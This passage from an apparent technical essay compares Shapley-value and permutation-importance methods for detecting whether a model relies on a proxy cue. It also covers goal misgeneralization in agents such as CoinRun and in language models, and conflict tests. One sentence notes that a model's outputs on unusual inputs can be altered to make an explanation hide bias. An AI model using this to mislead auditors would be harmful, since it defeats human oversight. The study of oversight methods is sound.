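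König and colleagues also prove that a feature the model doesn't use always scores zero, whichever other features the replacement takes into account. Replacing its value doesn't change the output, so the loss stays the same. A nonzero score from either kind of shuffling therefore shows that the model uses the feature, though both kinds can miss a feature that the model relies on.

Some statisticians use "marginal" in a different sense from the one here. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses "marginal importance" to mean how much better one can predict with a feature alone than with no features, which is a data-level quantity.

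### Dividing up a single prediction

Permutation importance averages over many cases, but an overseer may want to know why a model gave a particular output. The most popular tools for explaining a single output use Shapley values. Here, Shapley values divide the difference between the model's output on one input and its average output among the features, rather than dividing predictive accuracy as they did above.

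The calculation starts from a *value function* v(S), the output to expect if only the features in the set S are known. Imagine revealing the features one at a time in random order. Each feature gets credit for the change in v when it is revealed, and its Shapley value is the average of that credit over all orders. For *p* features,

φⱼ = Σ [|S|! (*p* − |S| − 1)! / *p*!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all sets S that don't contain j. With only C and P there are two orders, so

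φ(P) = ½[v({P}) − v(∅)] + ½[v({C, P}) − v({C})].

A well-known theorem singles out Shapley values as the only division that satisfies a short list of fairness axioms. This sounds as if it should settle matters. But as Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) show in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, the theorem takes the value function as given, and researchers have used many different ones. Two of them matter most here, and they differ in how they fill in the unknown features:

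- *Interventional* Shapley values use marginal replacement: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)], where the unknown features keep their usual joint distribution whatever the known ones are.
- *Observational* Shapley values use conditional replacement: v(S) = E[f(X) ∣ X_S = x_S], where the unknown features follow their distribution given the known ones.

Take the input on which both cues are 1. Model P outputs 1 there and 0.5 on average, so there is 0.5 to divide.

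| Known features | v, interventional | v, observational |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| P | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| C and P | 1 | 1 |

The two columns differ only where C is known and P isn't. Marginal replacement sets P to 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the expected output stays at 0.5. Conditional replacement sets P to 1 in 99% of cases, because C is 1. Observational values therefore give C credit for accurately predicting Model P's output, even though Model P doesn't use C.

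### The scores side by side

The next table lists all the measures for Model P. Numbers that depend on the input are for C = 1, P = 1.

| Measure | Score of P at *a* = 0.99 | Score of C at *a* = 0.99 | Scores of P and C as *a* approaches 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance, marginal | 0.5 − 0.01 = 0.49 | 0.01 − 0.01 = 0 | 0.5 and 0 |
| Permutation importance, conditional | 0.01 − 0.01 = 0 | 0.01 − 0.01 = 0 | 0 and 0 |
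| Half the mean squared change in output, marginal | ½ × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 and 0 |
| Half the mean squared change in output, conditional | ½ × 2 × 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 | 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Interventional Shapley value | ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 0.5) = 0.5 | ½(0.5 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0 | 0.5 and 0 |
| Observational Shapley value | ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 0.99) = 0.255 | ½(0.99 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.245 | 0.25 and 0.25 |

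Every measure that uses marginal replacement gives the proxy P a substantial score and the intended cue C a score of zero, and the difference doesn't shrink when the correlation is stronger. Measures that use conditional replacement go wrong in two ways. Conditional permutation gives P almost no credit or none. Observational Shapley values must add up to 0.5, so the credit P loses goes to C, which gets nearly half the total.

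That second error is the more dangerous one for an overseer, I would have thought obvious, since it looks like good news.

 An auditor who saw a score of 0.245 for the intended cue would naturally conclude that the model was using it.

Observational values also do little to distinguish one model from another. For Model C, the same calculation gives 0.255 to C and 0.245 to P, so the two models' scores differ by 0.01. At *a* = 1 they are identical, because conditional replacement then produces only inputs on which the models give the same output. The scores differ more when the cues conflict. With C = 0 and P = 1, Model P's observational values are 0.745 for P and −0.245 for C, while Model C's are 0.245 for P and −0.745 for C. But Model P outputs 1 on this input and Model C outputs 0, so the outputs alone are enough to tell the models apart.

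### The argument for breaking the correlation

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that marginal replacement is right in principle and conditional replacement is a mistake. Their argument is about causes, and it goes roughly as follows:

1. A program's inputs cause its output. This is a claim about the program only. In the world, the causation may run the other way, as when a disease causes the symptoms that a program uses to diagnose it.
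2. The value that a program receives is distinct from the property it describes. The two normally match, but someone could type the wrong age into a form without making the applicant any older. The argument therefore needs no causal model of the world outside the program.
3. To ask what an input contributed to the output is to ask about an intervention: what would the program have done if someone had fixed some of its inputs and let the others vary?
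4. Fixing some inputs by hand doesn't affect the others, so the others keep their ordinary joint distribution.
5. The expected output under the intervention is therefore E[f(x_S, X_rest)], which is the marginal expectation.

Someone who observes that C is 1 should expect P to be 1 as well, but setting the program's entry for C to 1 gives no information about its entry for P. Conditional replacement treats the set value as an observation, so it mixes the effect of one input with the effects of whatever usually accompanies it.

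Janzing and colleagues illustrate the mistake with a feature that the program ignores. Let f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, where both features are 0 or 1 with equal probability and always match. With conditional expectations, learning x₂ first moves the expected output from 1/2 to x₁, and learning it after x₁ changes nothing. The Shapley value of x₂ is therefore ½(x₁ − ½) + ½ × 0 = x₁/2 − 1/4, which is never zero, whereas marginal expectations give x₂ a value of zero. This is the two-cue example at *a* = 1, with the proxy as x₁ and the intended cue as x₂.

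The result is consistent with the usual Shapley axiom that an irrelevant player gets nothing. Janzing and colleagues explain that the axiom applies to the value function v, and the conditional version of v changes when x₂ becomes known. But the user wanted to know about f, which ignores x₂.

Sundararajan and Najmi had already given an example in which an unused feature gets half the credit. The model is f(x, y) = y², and the input is x = 5, y = 5. This input is very rare, and in all other cases x is 1 and y is 1 or 2. The output is 25, the average is about 2.5, and observational values give x and y about 11.25 each. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that in a fairness audit, a protected attribute could get a large score from a model that doesn't use it. They also trained a linear model on the records of 442 diabetes patients. The model ignored seven of its ten features, but all seven still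 got credit.

Their paper also describes a problem with estimating the conditional expectations directly from the data. If each of a patient's measurements is unique to that patient, any one of them identifies the patient. Whichever feature comes first then gets all the credit, and averaging over the possible orders gives every feature the same score. Smoothing the data avoids this, but the scores then depend on how much smoothing the analyst chooses.

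Janzing and colleagues support their argument with experiments on linear models, in which observational values had larger errors than interventional ones. The experiments add little, because they define a feature's true contribution as its coefficient times its distance from the average, which for a linear model is the interventional Shapley value. The argument therefore has to be judged on its reasoning, and the crucial step is step 3. Anyone who wants to know what a program does with its inputs should accept that step, but some people compute feature importance to learn something else.

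### The argument for keeping it

Strobl and colleagues instead wanted to find out which features bear on an outcome. In their example, hospitals with higher rates of surgical complications also have higher mortality. The association disappears among equally ill patients, because hospitals that take more serious cases have more of both. Once a predictor takes into account how ill the patients are, the complication rate adds little or nothing, so a conditional measure gives it a low score, while a marginal measure may give it a high one.

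Strobl and colleagues explain the difference in terms of null hypotheses. Marginal shuffling breaks a feature's link with the answer and with the other features, so a positive score can come from either. They are interested only in the link with the answer. Conditional shuffling leaves the links among features intact, so a positive score must come from the information the feature adds about the answer.

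A simulation generated an outcome from twelve features. The first four were strongly correlated with one another (0.9), and the fourth had no effect on the outcome. Marginal permutation importance greatly overstated the importance of the correlated features relative to their true coefficients. Conditional importance came closer, but still overstated the importance of correlated features with small or zero coefficients.

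Whether this is an error depends on what the score is supposed to describe. The forests in the simulation did split on the fourth feature, and when the algorithm could consider only one randomly chosen feature at each split, it used the fourth feature for first splits as often as the features with the largest effects. A high score for that feature is misleading about how the data arose, but it fairly describes a forest that uses the feature.

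The same applies to Chamma and colleagues' analysis of false positives. They show that, in a linear model, the marginal importance of a feature whose true coefficient is zero doesn't go to zero even with unlimited test data. But their formula for the importance has the feature's *fitted* coefficient as a factor, so the importance is zero if the model gives the feature no weight. Suppose the outcome equals x₂, the model has learned (x₁ + x₂)/2, and the two features have variance 1 and are almost always equal. The marginal importance of x₁ is then about 1/2. A scientist would call this a false positive because the true coefficient of x₁ is zero, but it correctly alerts an overseer who doesn't want the model to use x₁.

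Statisticians have disagreed about whether correlation between features raises or lowers marginal importance, but their results are compatible because they held different quantities fixed. Gregorutti and colleagues, who find that it lowers importance, consider two features that are equally correlated with the outcome, and hold that correlation fixed while increasing the correlation *c* between the features. The best linear model then gives each feature a weight proportional to 1/(1 + *c*). Importance is proportional to the squared weight, so it falls to a quarter of its original value as *c* goes from 0 to 1. Strobl and colleagues instead held the true coefficients fixed. In both cases, correlation affects which model training produces. Once a linear model is fixed, half the mean squared change in its output under marginal replacement equals the squared weight times the feature's variance,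 however correlated the features are.

Conditional importance is useful for deciding whether a medical measurement is worth acquiring on top of the ones a doctor already has, which is what Chamma and colleagues want to know. Debeer and Strobl (2020), in *Conditional permutation importance revisited*, imagine a company with two new screening tests for a disease. The company should pick the test that predicts the disease best by itself if doctors will use only one test, or the one that adds most to an established test if they will use the two together. Debeer and Strobl treat the two perspectives as ends of a scale and leave the choice to the researcher. This position is softer than that of the 2008 paper, which presented conditional importance as closer to the truth. A letter on terminology, *On the term ‘interaction’ and related phrases*, likewise describes giving credit to correlated features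 as "not outright wrong".

The strongest practical complaint about marginal replacement is that it can run a model on combinations of features unlike anything in its training data. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) emphasizes this problem for permutation, and Frye and others have made the same argument about Shapley values.

### True to the model or true to the data

Chen and colleagues, who include the two creators of the popular SHAP software for computing Shapley values, think the choice depends on whether the user wants to explain the model or the data. They call interventional values "true to the model" and observational values "true to the data".

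In their linear example, f = x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃, each feature has mean 0 and variance 1, and the input is (1, 1, 1). The interventional values are 1, 2 and 3, whatever the correlations. If x₂ and x₃ are normally distributed with correlation ρ, their observational values are 2 + ρ/2 and 3 − ρ/2. When ρ = 1, both values are 2.5, even though the coefficients are 2 and 3.

They then tested both versions on tasks that favor different answers. For the first, they trained a model on a large set of loans to predict which borrowers would default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and set the top features to their averages, one after another, to see how far the predicted risk would fall. It fell much further with the interventional ranking. Some of the credit in the observational ranking had gone to features that the model hardly used, and changing those does nothing for an applicant.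 (The result is close to guaranteed, since for a linear model the interventional ranking puts the most effective changes first. But it's the right test if the applicant wants to change the model's decision.)

For the second task, they took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a lasso, a kind of linear model that tends to pick one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the interventional one. When the lasso picked the wrong gene from a group, observational values still gave some credit to the right one.

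The researchers got much the same benefit without observational values by replacing the lasso with an elastic net, which spreads weight over correlated features. Interventional values then recovered more of the true genes too. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while calculating the observational values took six hours.

An overseer who asks about a proxy is asking about the model, so by Chen and colleagues' criteria the overseer should use interventional values. They recommend these values for most attempts to explain a model, and the one exception they suggest is detecting hidden bias. They trained a model to predict mortality from four features, leaving out body mass index. Observational values still gave the index some credit because it correlates with features that the model did use, such as waist circumference. Observational values could likewise reveal that a hiring model tracks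 an applicant's sex through other features. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that one can also find such stand-ins from correlations.

König and colleagues have a neater method. They measure the importance of a feature that the model uses, first with marginal replacement and then with replacement conditional on the sensitive attribute. If the importance drops, some of it came from the feature's association with that attribute. In the two-cue example, the importance of P drops from 0.49 to 0 when the replacement is conditional on C. All of P's contribution to Model P's accuracy therefore comes from its association with C, which is a fair definition of a proxy. The marginal score shows that the model relies on P, and the drop explains why that helped in training.

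Raskutti and colleagues point out that a feature the model ignores always gets an interventional value of zero, but a feature the model uses can also get zero if its positive effects in some combinations cancel its negative effects in others. An overseer should therefore check a feature's scores on many inputs before concluding that the model ignores it.

It is also easy to use the wrong version by accident. SHAP's creators defined its values with conditional expectations in 2017, but approximated these with marginal ones because they were easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues thought the approximation was right and the definition wrong, and wrote partly to stop others from "improving" the software. Recent papers still disagree about which version is the usual one. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) describes the interventional (marginal)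 version as the most common, while *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard, and both cite the same 2017 paper. According to *RelShap* (2026), Kernel SHAP, the variant that works with any model, uses marginal replacement by default. An overseer who receives a table of "SHAP values" from a supplier needs to ask how the software filled in the missing features, since the intended cue in Model P scores 0 under one method and 0.245 under the other.

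## Models that agree on the training data and differ elsewhere

When the two cues always agree, Model C and Model P have identical observational Shapley values, and no better software could separate them. The reason is general, and it applies to many measures besides Shapley values:

1. A model that follows the intended cue and a model that follows a proxy can give the same output on every training input.
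2. A measure that runs a model only on inputs in the support of the training distribution gives both models the same scores.
3. So no such measure can tell the two models apart. To find out which one training produced, an overseer has to run the model on other inputs or look inside it.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. The two-cue table at *a* = 1 shows that models can agree on every training input and still follow different cues. Mishra and colleagues found the same with real models. When the right answer was always option A, some models learned to solve the problems and others learned to choose A. The premise about measures needs a little more argument.

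### Same outputs, same scores

*Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) shows that two models have the same observational Shapley values if they have the same outputs on every input the data could contain. Shapley values are calculated from v(S), the model's average output over those inputs given the known features S, and this average is the same for both models for every set S. The same reasoning applies to conditional permutation importance, the association between a feature and the model's output, and accuracy on any test set drawn from the training distribution.

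The paper also calculates how many models can share one set of scores. Suppose *n* features arise from only *d* hidden quantities, with negligible noise. The features then satisfy *n* − *d* equations, each setting an expression to zero. Adding one of these expressions to one of the model's inputs changes the model but not its outputs on the data, where the expression is always zero. With *n* − *d* expressions and *n* inputs, there are *n*(*n* − *d*) independent ways to do this. For two cues that always agree, the only equation is P − C = 0. Model C outputs C, and adding P − C to its input turns it into Model P, because it then outputs C + (P − C) = P.

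Frye and colleagues count this in favor of observational values, because they think models that behave alike on the data should get the same explanation. But an explanation that fits both models doesn't help an overseer find out which one training produced.

We learn little about an accurate model from its observational values. As its predicted probabilities approach the true ones, v(S) approaches the probability of the answer given the features in S, which doesn't depend on the model. Frye and colleagues checked this with a random forest that predicted whether people had taken LSD from their use of ten other drugs. They trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of features and calculated how much accuracy each feature added on average. The results agreed with the original forest's observational values, so those values were data-level facts in the terms used above.

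Observational Shapley values also depend on which columns the analyst includes, as Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) show in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. At *a* = 1, Model P's observational values on an input where both cues are 1 are 0.25 for each cue. If the data contained a second copy of the intended cue, each of the three columns would get a third of the total, so the intended cue's combined share would rise from one-half to two-thirds, although Model P ignores both copies.

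### When the models only mostly agree

Outside toy examples, models rarely agree on every training input, because the cues usually conflict in some of them. But a few such inputs may not be enough to rule out Model P.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove that an agent can learn to pursue a proxy goal even when some of its training levels distinguish that goal from the true one. They consider an agent that trains on many levels, such as different mazes, with rewards between 0 and 1. A level is "distinguishing" if an agent that pursues the proxy goal as well as possible can fall well short of the best true reward there. Suppose a share α of the training levels are distinguishing, and training stops at a policy whose average true reward is within ε of the best possible. If α is no larger than ε, that policy may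 pursue the proxy perfectly, because such a policy loses nothing on the other levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most α.

In deployment, the distinguishing levels may be much more common. If their share is β, the same policy loses at least β times its shortfall on each such level. For the two cues, Model P's error rate is 1 − *a* in training and β in deployment. The theorem shows only that this can happen, because it doesn't cover which solutions training favors.

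Their experiments show that this also happens in practice. In one, a simulated mouse was rewarded for reaching cheese, which was nearly always in the top left corner of a maze. Ordinary training produced a mouse that went to the corner unless at least about 10% of the training levels had the cheese elsewhere. A game with keys and chests had a similar threshold. When the proxy was a dish that sat with the cheese, separating the two in 1% of levels was enough to prevent the failure. These thresholds differ tenfold between quite similar games, so I don't expect any fixed percentage to be safe in general.

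The learned behavior can also fall between the two goals. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples and avoid monsters, and it could pick up shields for protection. Monsters were almost always present in the 25-step training episodes, so collecting shields was sensible. In 200-step episodes, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples, though not as exclusively as an agent whose only goal was shields. Training did contain the information needed to avoid this, because the agent had been rewarded for apples and never for shields.

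Approximate agreement also changes what a measure can detect. At *a* = 0.99, the observational values of Models C and P on an ordinary input differ by 0.01. If outputs lie between 0 and 1, two models' values of v(S) differ by at most the models' rate of disagreement on inputs that match the known features. This bound doesn't hold if the outputs have no limit. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) proves that two models can agree closely on a region with nearly all the probability and still have observational values that are arbitrarily far apart.

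The argument needs a correction when agreement is less than perfect, because a measure confined to the support can then distinguish the models. It can do so only through the few inputs on which they disagree, and averaging over the rest makes the difference hard to detect. At *a* = 0.99, an overseer needs about 300 random inputs for a 95% chance of including at least one on which the models disagree. At *a* = 0.9999, the number is about 30,000. Selecting or constructing such inputs is much more efficient.

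### Impossible inputs

Marginal replacement automatically creates inputs whose features conflict, and many statisticians object to such inputs. In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) imagine a model that takes both sex and pregnancy as features. Shuffling the pregnancy column makes the model predict outcomes for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women. The training data contains no pregnant men, so the model's output for them depends on how it happens to extrapolate.

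In the main simulation, the outcome was a weighted sum of ten features, the first five with equal weights. The first two had a correlation of 0.9. When the model was a random forest or a neural network, permutation importance ranked these two above the other three equally weighted features, and often above a feature with a larger weight. The ranking was correct for a linear model, so shuffling alone did not cause the error.

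A smaller simulation shows what went wrong. The outcome was x₁ plus noise, x₂ had no effect, and x₁ and x₂ had a correlation of 0.9. The forest's output varied almost entirely with x₁ where there were data. There were hardly any data where one feature was high and the other low, so each tree used the average from a nearby group of training points. Which group it used could depend on x₂, so changing x₂ alone often changed the output.

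Hooker and Mentch call the resulting importance scores misleading. The scores are misleading about how the outcome depends on x₂, but the forest's output does change with x₂ in the corners with no training data. That change matters only if the forest will receive inputs from those corners.

Two models can have different interventional Shapley values even when they give the same outputs in use. Kumar and colleagues describe a dataset in which a third feature is the product of the other two, X₃ = X₁·X₂. Computing interventional Shapley values requires running the model on inputs that combine the actual X₁ and X₂ with an X₃ from another case, so X₃ no longer equals X₁·X₂. Suppose one model outputs X₃ and another multiplies X₁ by X₂ itself. Interventional values give X₃ all the credit in the first model and none in the second. The two models' outputs will match in use unless someone changes the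 code that computes X₃.

The same problem arises with text, where many methods test a word's importance by deleting it or replacing it with a placeholder. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, give the example of a model that learns the sentiment of single words. If the placeholder never occurred in training, the model's output for it depends largely on the random initialization and the training settings. The importance score then depends on them too, although people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data.

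Hase and colleagues propose adding such inputs to the training data by pairing each ordinary text with a copy that has the same label but most of its words removed. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points over six datasets. It also produces a different model, so it doesn't help someone who has to judge a model already in use. They concede that, for a single trained model, the replacement unambiguously caused the change in prediction.

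Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) make the most recent version of the objection in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*. They fitted a linear model with interaction terms to the Boston house price data. Shuffling a zoning variable increased the squared error by about 220, but a shuffle that preserved the correlations between variables increased it by only 0.72. One house had an actual price of 8.8 and a predicted price of 6.0. To compute its Shapley values, the software ran the model on combinations of feature values for which it predicted prices as low as −1,000. The effect was generally small for a random forest and a neural network trained on the same data, although the network's scores for two variables were inflated.

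They propose three kinds of repair:

- *Shuffled residuals.* Convert each feature to a bell-curve scale, shuffle only the part that the others can't predict, as Chamma and colleagues do, and convert back.
- *Knockoffs.* On the same bell-curve scale, generate artificial copies of the features that have the same correlations as the originals, and use these as replacements.
- *Small steps.* Divide a feature's range into short intervals, move each case only from one end of its interval to the other, and measure the change in output.

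The first two reproduce the data's distribution if a bell-curve model describes the correlations, which makes them forms of conditional replacement. This also affects the paper's "ground truth". The paper reuses Hooker and Mentch's formula, in which x₁ has a coefficient of 1. It sets the true importance of x₁ at 0.167 when the features are independent but 0.033 when x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 0.9, even though the formula is the same in both cases. Under ordinary shuffling, the linear model and the neural network still had scores near 0.167 for x₁ when the features were correlated, which the paper counts as an error. For someone asking whether the model relies on x₁, 0.167 is the better answer.

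The small-step method is more promising for an overseer. One version, based on the squared slope of the output, gave x₁ and x₂ the same importance as the uncorrelated features with equal coefficients, which is correct if we want to measure how much the model relies on each feature. Another version, based on the squared change itself, was far from the paper's ground truth and varied with the choice of intervals. Neither version works for a yes-or-no cue, which can't change by a small amount, and if two features are always equal, changing one even slightly creates an input outside the data. Small steps also can't detect a model that switches to the proxy only when the cues are far apart.

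Marginal replacement is wrong even in principle when the model is supposed to look for a correlation, because it breaks that correlation. Frye and colleagues trained a model to spot outliers among cases with 20 features. Normally all 20 were noisy readings of the same hidden 0 or 1, but in outliers the first five were readings of the opposite value. The right explanation of an outlier is therefore that those five features don't match the rest. Interventional values failed to rank them as the top five in a quarter of cases at the lowest noise level and in two-thirds at the highest. Marginal replacement mixes features from different cases, which creates new outliers and spoils the comparison.

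Finally, a model's outputs on unusual inputs seldom affect its accuracy, so someone who wants to hide a bias can change those outputs until the explanation makes the model look unbiased.

### Using information without using the feature

Frye and colleagues also object that a model can use the information in a feature without taking the feature as an input. If the other features determine a person's sex, one can replace the model's sex input with a formula that computes sex from those features. The new model gives the same outputs on the data and treats men and women just as differently, but its interventional value for sex is zero.

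They came close to this in practice with a network that predicted from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000. They trained it further with a penalty for depending on the entry for sex. The new network made the same predictions as the old one on 98.5% of the data. Its interventional value for sex fell to zero, while the observational values of the two networks were similar.

I think Frye and colleagues are right about discrimination. The zero score for sex shouldn't reassure a regulator who wants to know how a model treats the men and women who actually apply. But the two networks differ in what they rely on. If the link between sex and the other columns changed, their predictions could diverge, and we wouldn't see this from identical scores. The zero is correct for the sex column, but it doesn't measure the network's use of information about sex, which other columns may carry.

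Kumar and colleagues call the choice between observational and interventional values a catch-22, because observational values require a model of how all the features are related, while interventional values require unrealistic inputs.

### Which inputs should count

Much of this disagreement is about which inputs matter. Taufiq and colleagues hold that a model's behavior on the data mainly characterizes it, which is reasonable if future inputs will resemble past ones. But goal misgeneralization is by definition a failure outside the training distribution, so a measure that uses only inputs from that distribution can't be expected to find it. Critics of extrapolation are still right that most inputs outside the distribution will never occur, so a model's behavior on them is harmless.

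An overseer should therefore test the model on inputs that could occur in deployment, whether or not they occurred in training. This requires choosing a replacement distribution and justifying the choice. The test should preserve correlations that hold by definition or by biology, such as X₃ = X₁·X₂ or the absence of pregnant men. It should break correlations that hold only because of how the designers collected the data or built the training environment, since those can fail in deployment.

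Taufiq and colleagues provide a way to put such a choice into a formula, although they mainly use it to stay near the data. Their *ManifoldShap* intervenes on the known features, as interventional values do, but discards any resulting input outside a chosen region Z:

v(S) = E[f(X) ∣ do(X_S = x_S), X ∈ Z].

The region might be where the data are dense, or another set of inputs the user cares about. For the two cues, the scores depend on which inputs Z contains. If Z contains only the inputs on which the cues agree, Models C and P get the same scores. If it contains all four rows of the table, Model P's score is 0.5 for the proxy and 0 for the intended cue, even if *a* = 1. At *a* = 0.99, each kind of conflict makes up 0.5% of the data, so a rule that discarded inputs rarer than 1% would remove the conflicts, which are the cases an overseer needs.

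An experiment in the same paper shows how this choice affects which feature ranks first. The correct answer was X₁, and X₂ had a correlation of 0.85 with it. One model output X₁ everywhere. Another did so in a region containing 99.9% of the data but added 5·X₂ outside it. For the model that ignored X₂, interventional values never ranked X₂ first, while ManifoldShap did in 4% of cases and observational values in more than 30%. For the other model, interventional values ranked X₂ first in more than half the cases and ManifoldShap in about 10%.

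Taufiq and colleagues treat the high figure for the altered model as an error, because the model's behavior on nearly all the data hadn't changed. I'd treat the figure as a correct warning if X₁ and X₂ might be less correlated in deployment than in training.

### Conflict tests and CoinRun

Replacing one entry of an input can produce a situation that makes no sense. A tester can instead build whole, realistic situations in which the intended cue and the proxy call for different outputs. Testing a model on such inputs is called a *conflict test*. In the two-cue example, one conflict input is enough to distinguish Model C from Model P. Real models need more inputs and some controls, as experiments with the video game CoinRun show.

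A CoinRun agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels that always had the coin at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same rewards. When they then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach, the agents still ran competently to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin.

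Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the test on a larger scale in *CoinRun*. They trained an agent on 100,000 levels and tested it on 50,000 others with the coin moved. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them. This is weak evidence that it partly learned the intended goal, because many coins lie on the way to the right-hand end. A simple program that chose at random among moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right got the coin in 55.50% of levels.

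The gap of 3.63 percentage points is too large to be chance with so many levels, but the agent need not have been pursuing the coin. A trained agent is better at avoiding monsters and lava, so it travels farther and runs into more coins. Videos support this explanation. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. At least some of the coins it missed were within reach, since another agent, trained with the researchers' own proprietary method, got the coin in 71.70% of the test levels after a person chose between two candidate goals for it.

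A better baseline would have the agent's skills but be unable to see the coin. Shah and colleagues created one by making the coin invisible, and their agent's reward was nearly the same as before. This directly tests reliance on the intended cue because it changes nothing else in the level. Langosco and colleagues also made the coin invisible and found that their agents missed visible coins somewhat less often than invisible ones, so the coin may have had a little influence.

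An agent that ignores the coin might be following "go right" or "go to the wall", since each level ends at a wall. To distinguish these, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent went through it all 114 times it got there, which supports "go right". However, the critic, which estimates future reward, gave the highest values to positions just before the wall. Testing only the critic would have identified a different proxy from the one that governed the agent's actions.

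In another of their experiments, an agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze. Its training was consistent with seeking either yellow objects or lines, and the designers hadn't said which they meant. In the test, the agent could go to a yellow gem or a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, not counting those in which the red line blocked the way. So it had learned to seek color rather than shape, which no score on the training mazes could have shown.

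Examples in which the goal and a proxy conflict are useful in training as well as testing. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization. In Shah and colleagues' version, spreading the coin over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to pursue it anywhere. In a maze task, however, Langosco and colleagues had to vary the cheese's position over quite a large corner region before the agent stopped using location as a guide.

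All these tests require someone to have thought of the proxy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead used an algorithm to search for levels with high *regret*, the gap between the best possible reward and what the agent got. An agent that follows a proxy has high regret when the cues conflict, so the search tends to find those levels and the agent trains on them more often. In the maze with cheese in the corner, all versions of this method prevented goal misgeneralization when 1% of the original levels distinguished the goal from the proxy, whereas ordinary training needed about 10%. With exact regret and the more flexible search, the method worked in all three games at every nonzero share they tested, down to 0.001%.

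Computing exact regret requires knowing the best possible reward in each level, which is easy in a small maze but hard elsewhere. In the keys-and-chests game, the more flexible search did worse than ordinary training when it had to estimate regret. The method also needs a reward that is correct on the conflict levels, so it can help with goal misgeneralization but not with reward hacking. A faulty reward that favors the proxy would make the regret of an agent that follows the proxy look low.

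### Conflict tests on language models

With language models, a tester can often write a short prompt on which two possible goals call for different behavior. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a large language model, ten worked examples in which it asked a user for the values of two unknown variables and then evaluated an expression. The examples fit the goal of asking for unknown values and the goal of always asking something equally well. Given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, the model asked "What's 6?" before answering. It handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, so the error didn't come from a general inability to do the task.

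Text makes it easy to introduce new proxies by accident. If the intended answer always comes first in a conflict test, a model that prefers whatever comes first will seem to follow the intended cue. *When Specifications Conflict* (2026) controls for this. It gives a model two contradictory rules in different formats and asks a question to which they give opposite answers. For example, one rule sets the minimum age for a drug at 12 and the other at 17. The test then reverses the order of the rules and swaps which rule appears in which format. Averaging the results cancels out any preference for the first rule or for the medically correct one, leaving the model's preference for a format. With two ways of labelling the sources and six pairs of formats, 166 conflicts become 7,968 trials per model.

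Researchers must also decide which rival rule to test against. *Which Differences Matter?* (2026), which studies whether models trained on some decision rules can apply new ones, uses as the rival the training rule that agrees most often with the new rule. It scores models separately on the questions where the two rules give different answers. This choice is sensible because an overall score is least likely to rule out the closest rival.

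Current agents can also respond to a cue that has no bearing on the task. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), a language model navigated simple grids. When it needed a key to open a door, it always succeeded. In another grid, two equally short paths led to the goal, and one of them had a key that opened nothing. The useless key systematically influenced the agent, perhaps because keys are needed to progress in so many games. This is weaker evidence than a conflict test would provide, since the agent gave up nothing by taking the path with the key. A conflict test would make that path longer, to see whether the key could override the goal.

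## Hard cases: dependence without a proxy, and proxies that single-feature tests miss

Model P both relies on the proxy and follows it, so an overseer using a reliance score reaches the right conclusion. But some models rely on an unwanted feature only to cancel it out, and others follow a proxy even though changing that proxy alone makes no difference on any input in the data.

### Features that cancel noise

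Let Z be the intended cue and N be noise unrelated to it. A model receives X₁ = Z + N and X₂ = N, and computes f = X₁ − X₂. Its output is exactly Z, so it follows the intended cue perfectly, even though X₂ is only noise. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses this example to show why it is risky to read a model's weights as importance. The weights here are 1 and −1, so the two features appear to contribute equally.

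Statisticians call X₂ a *suppressor*, a feature unrelated to the target that a model uses to remove noise from another feature. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) gives a medical example. A disease changes the level of a marker in the body. The marker's normal level differs between men and women, who get the disease equally often. A model that subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex makes better diagnoses than one that uses the marker alone. A clinician who learns that the model uses sex may wrongly conclude that sex affects the risk of disease.

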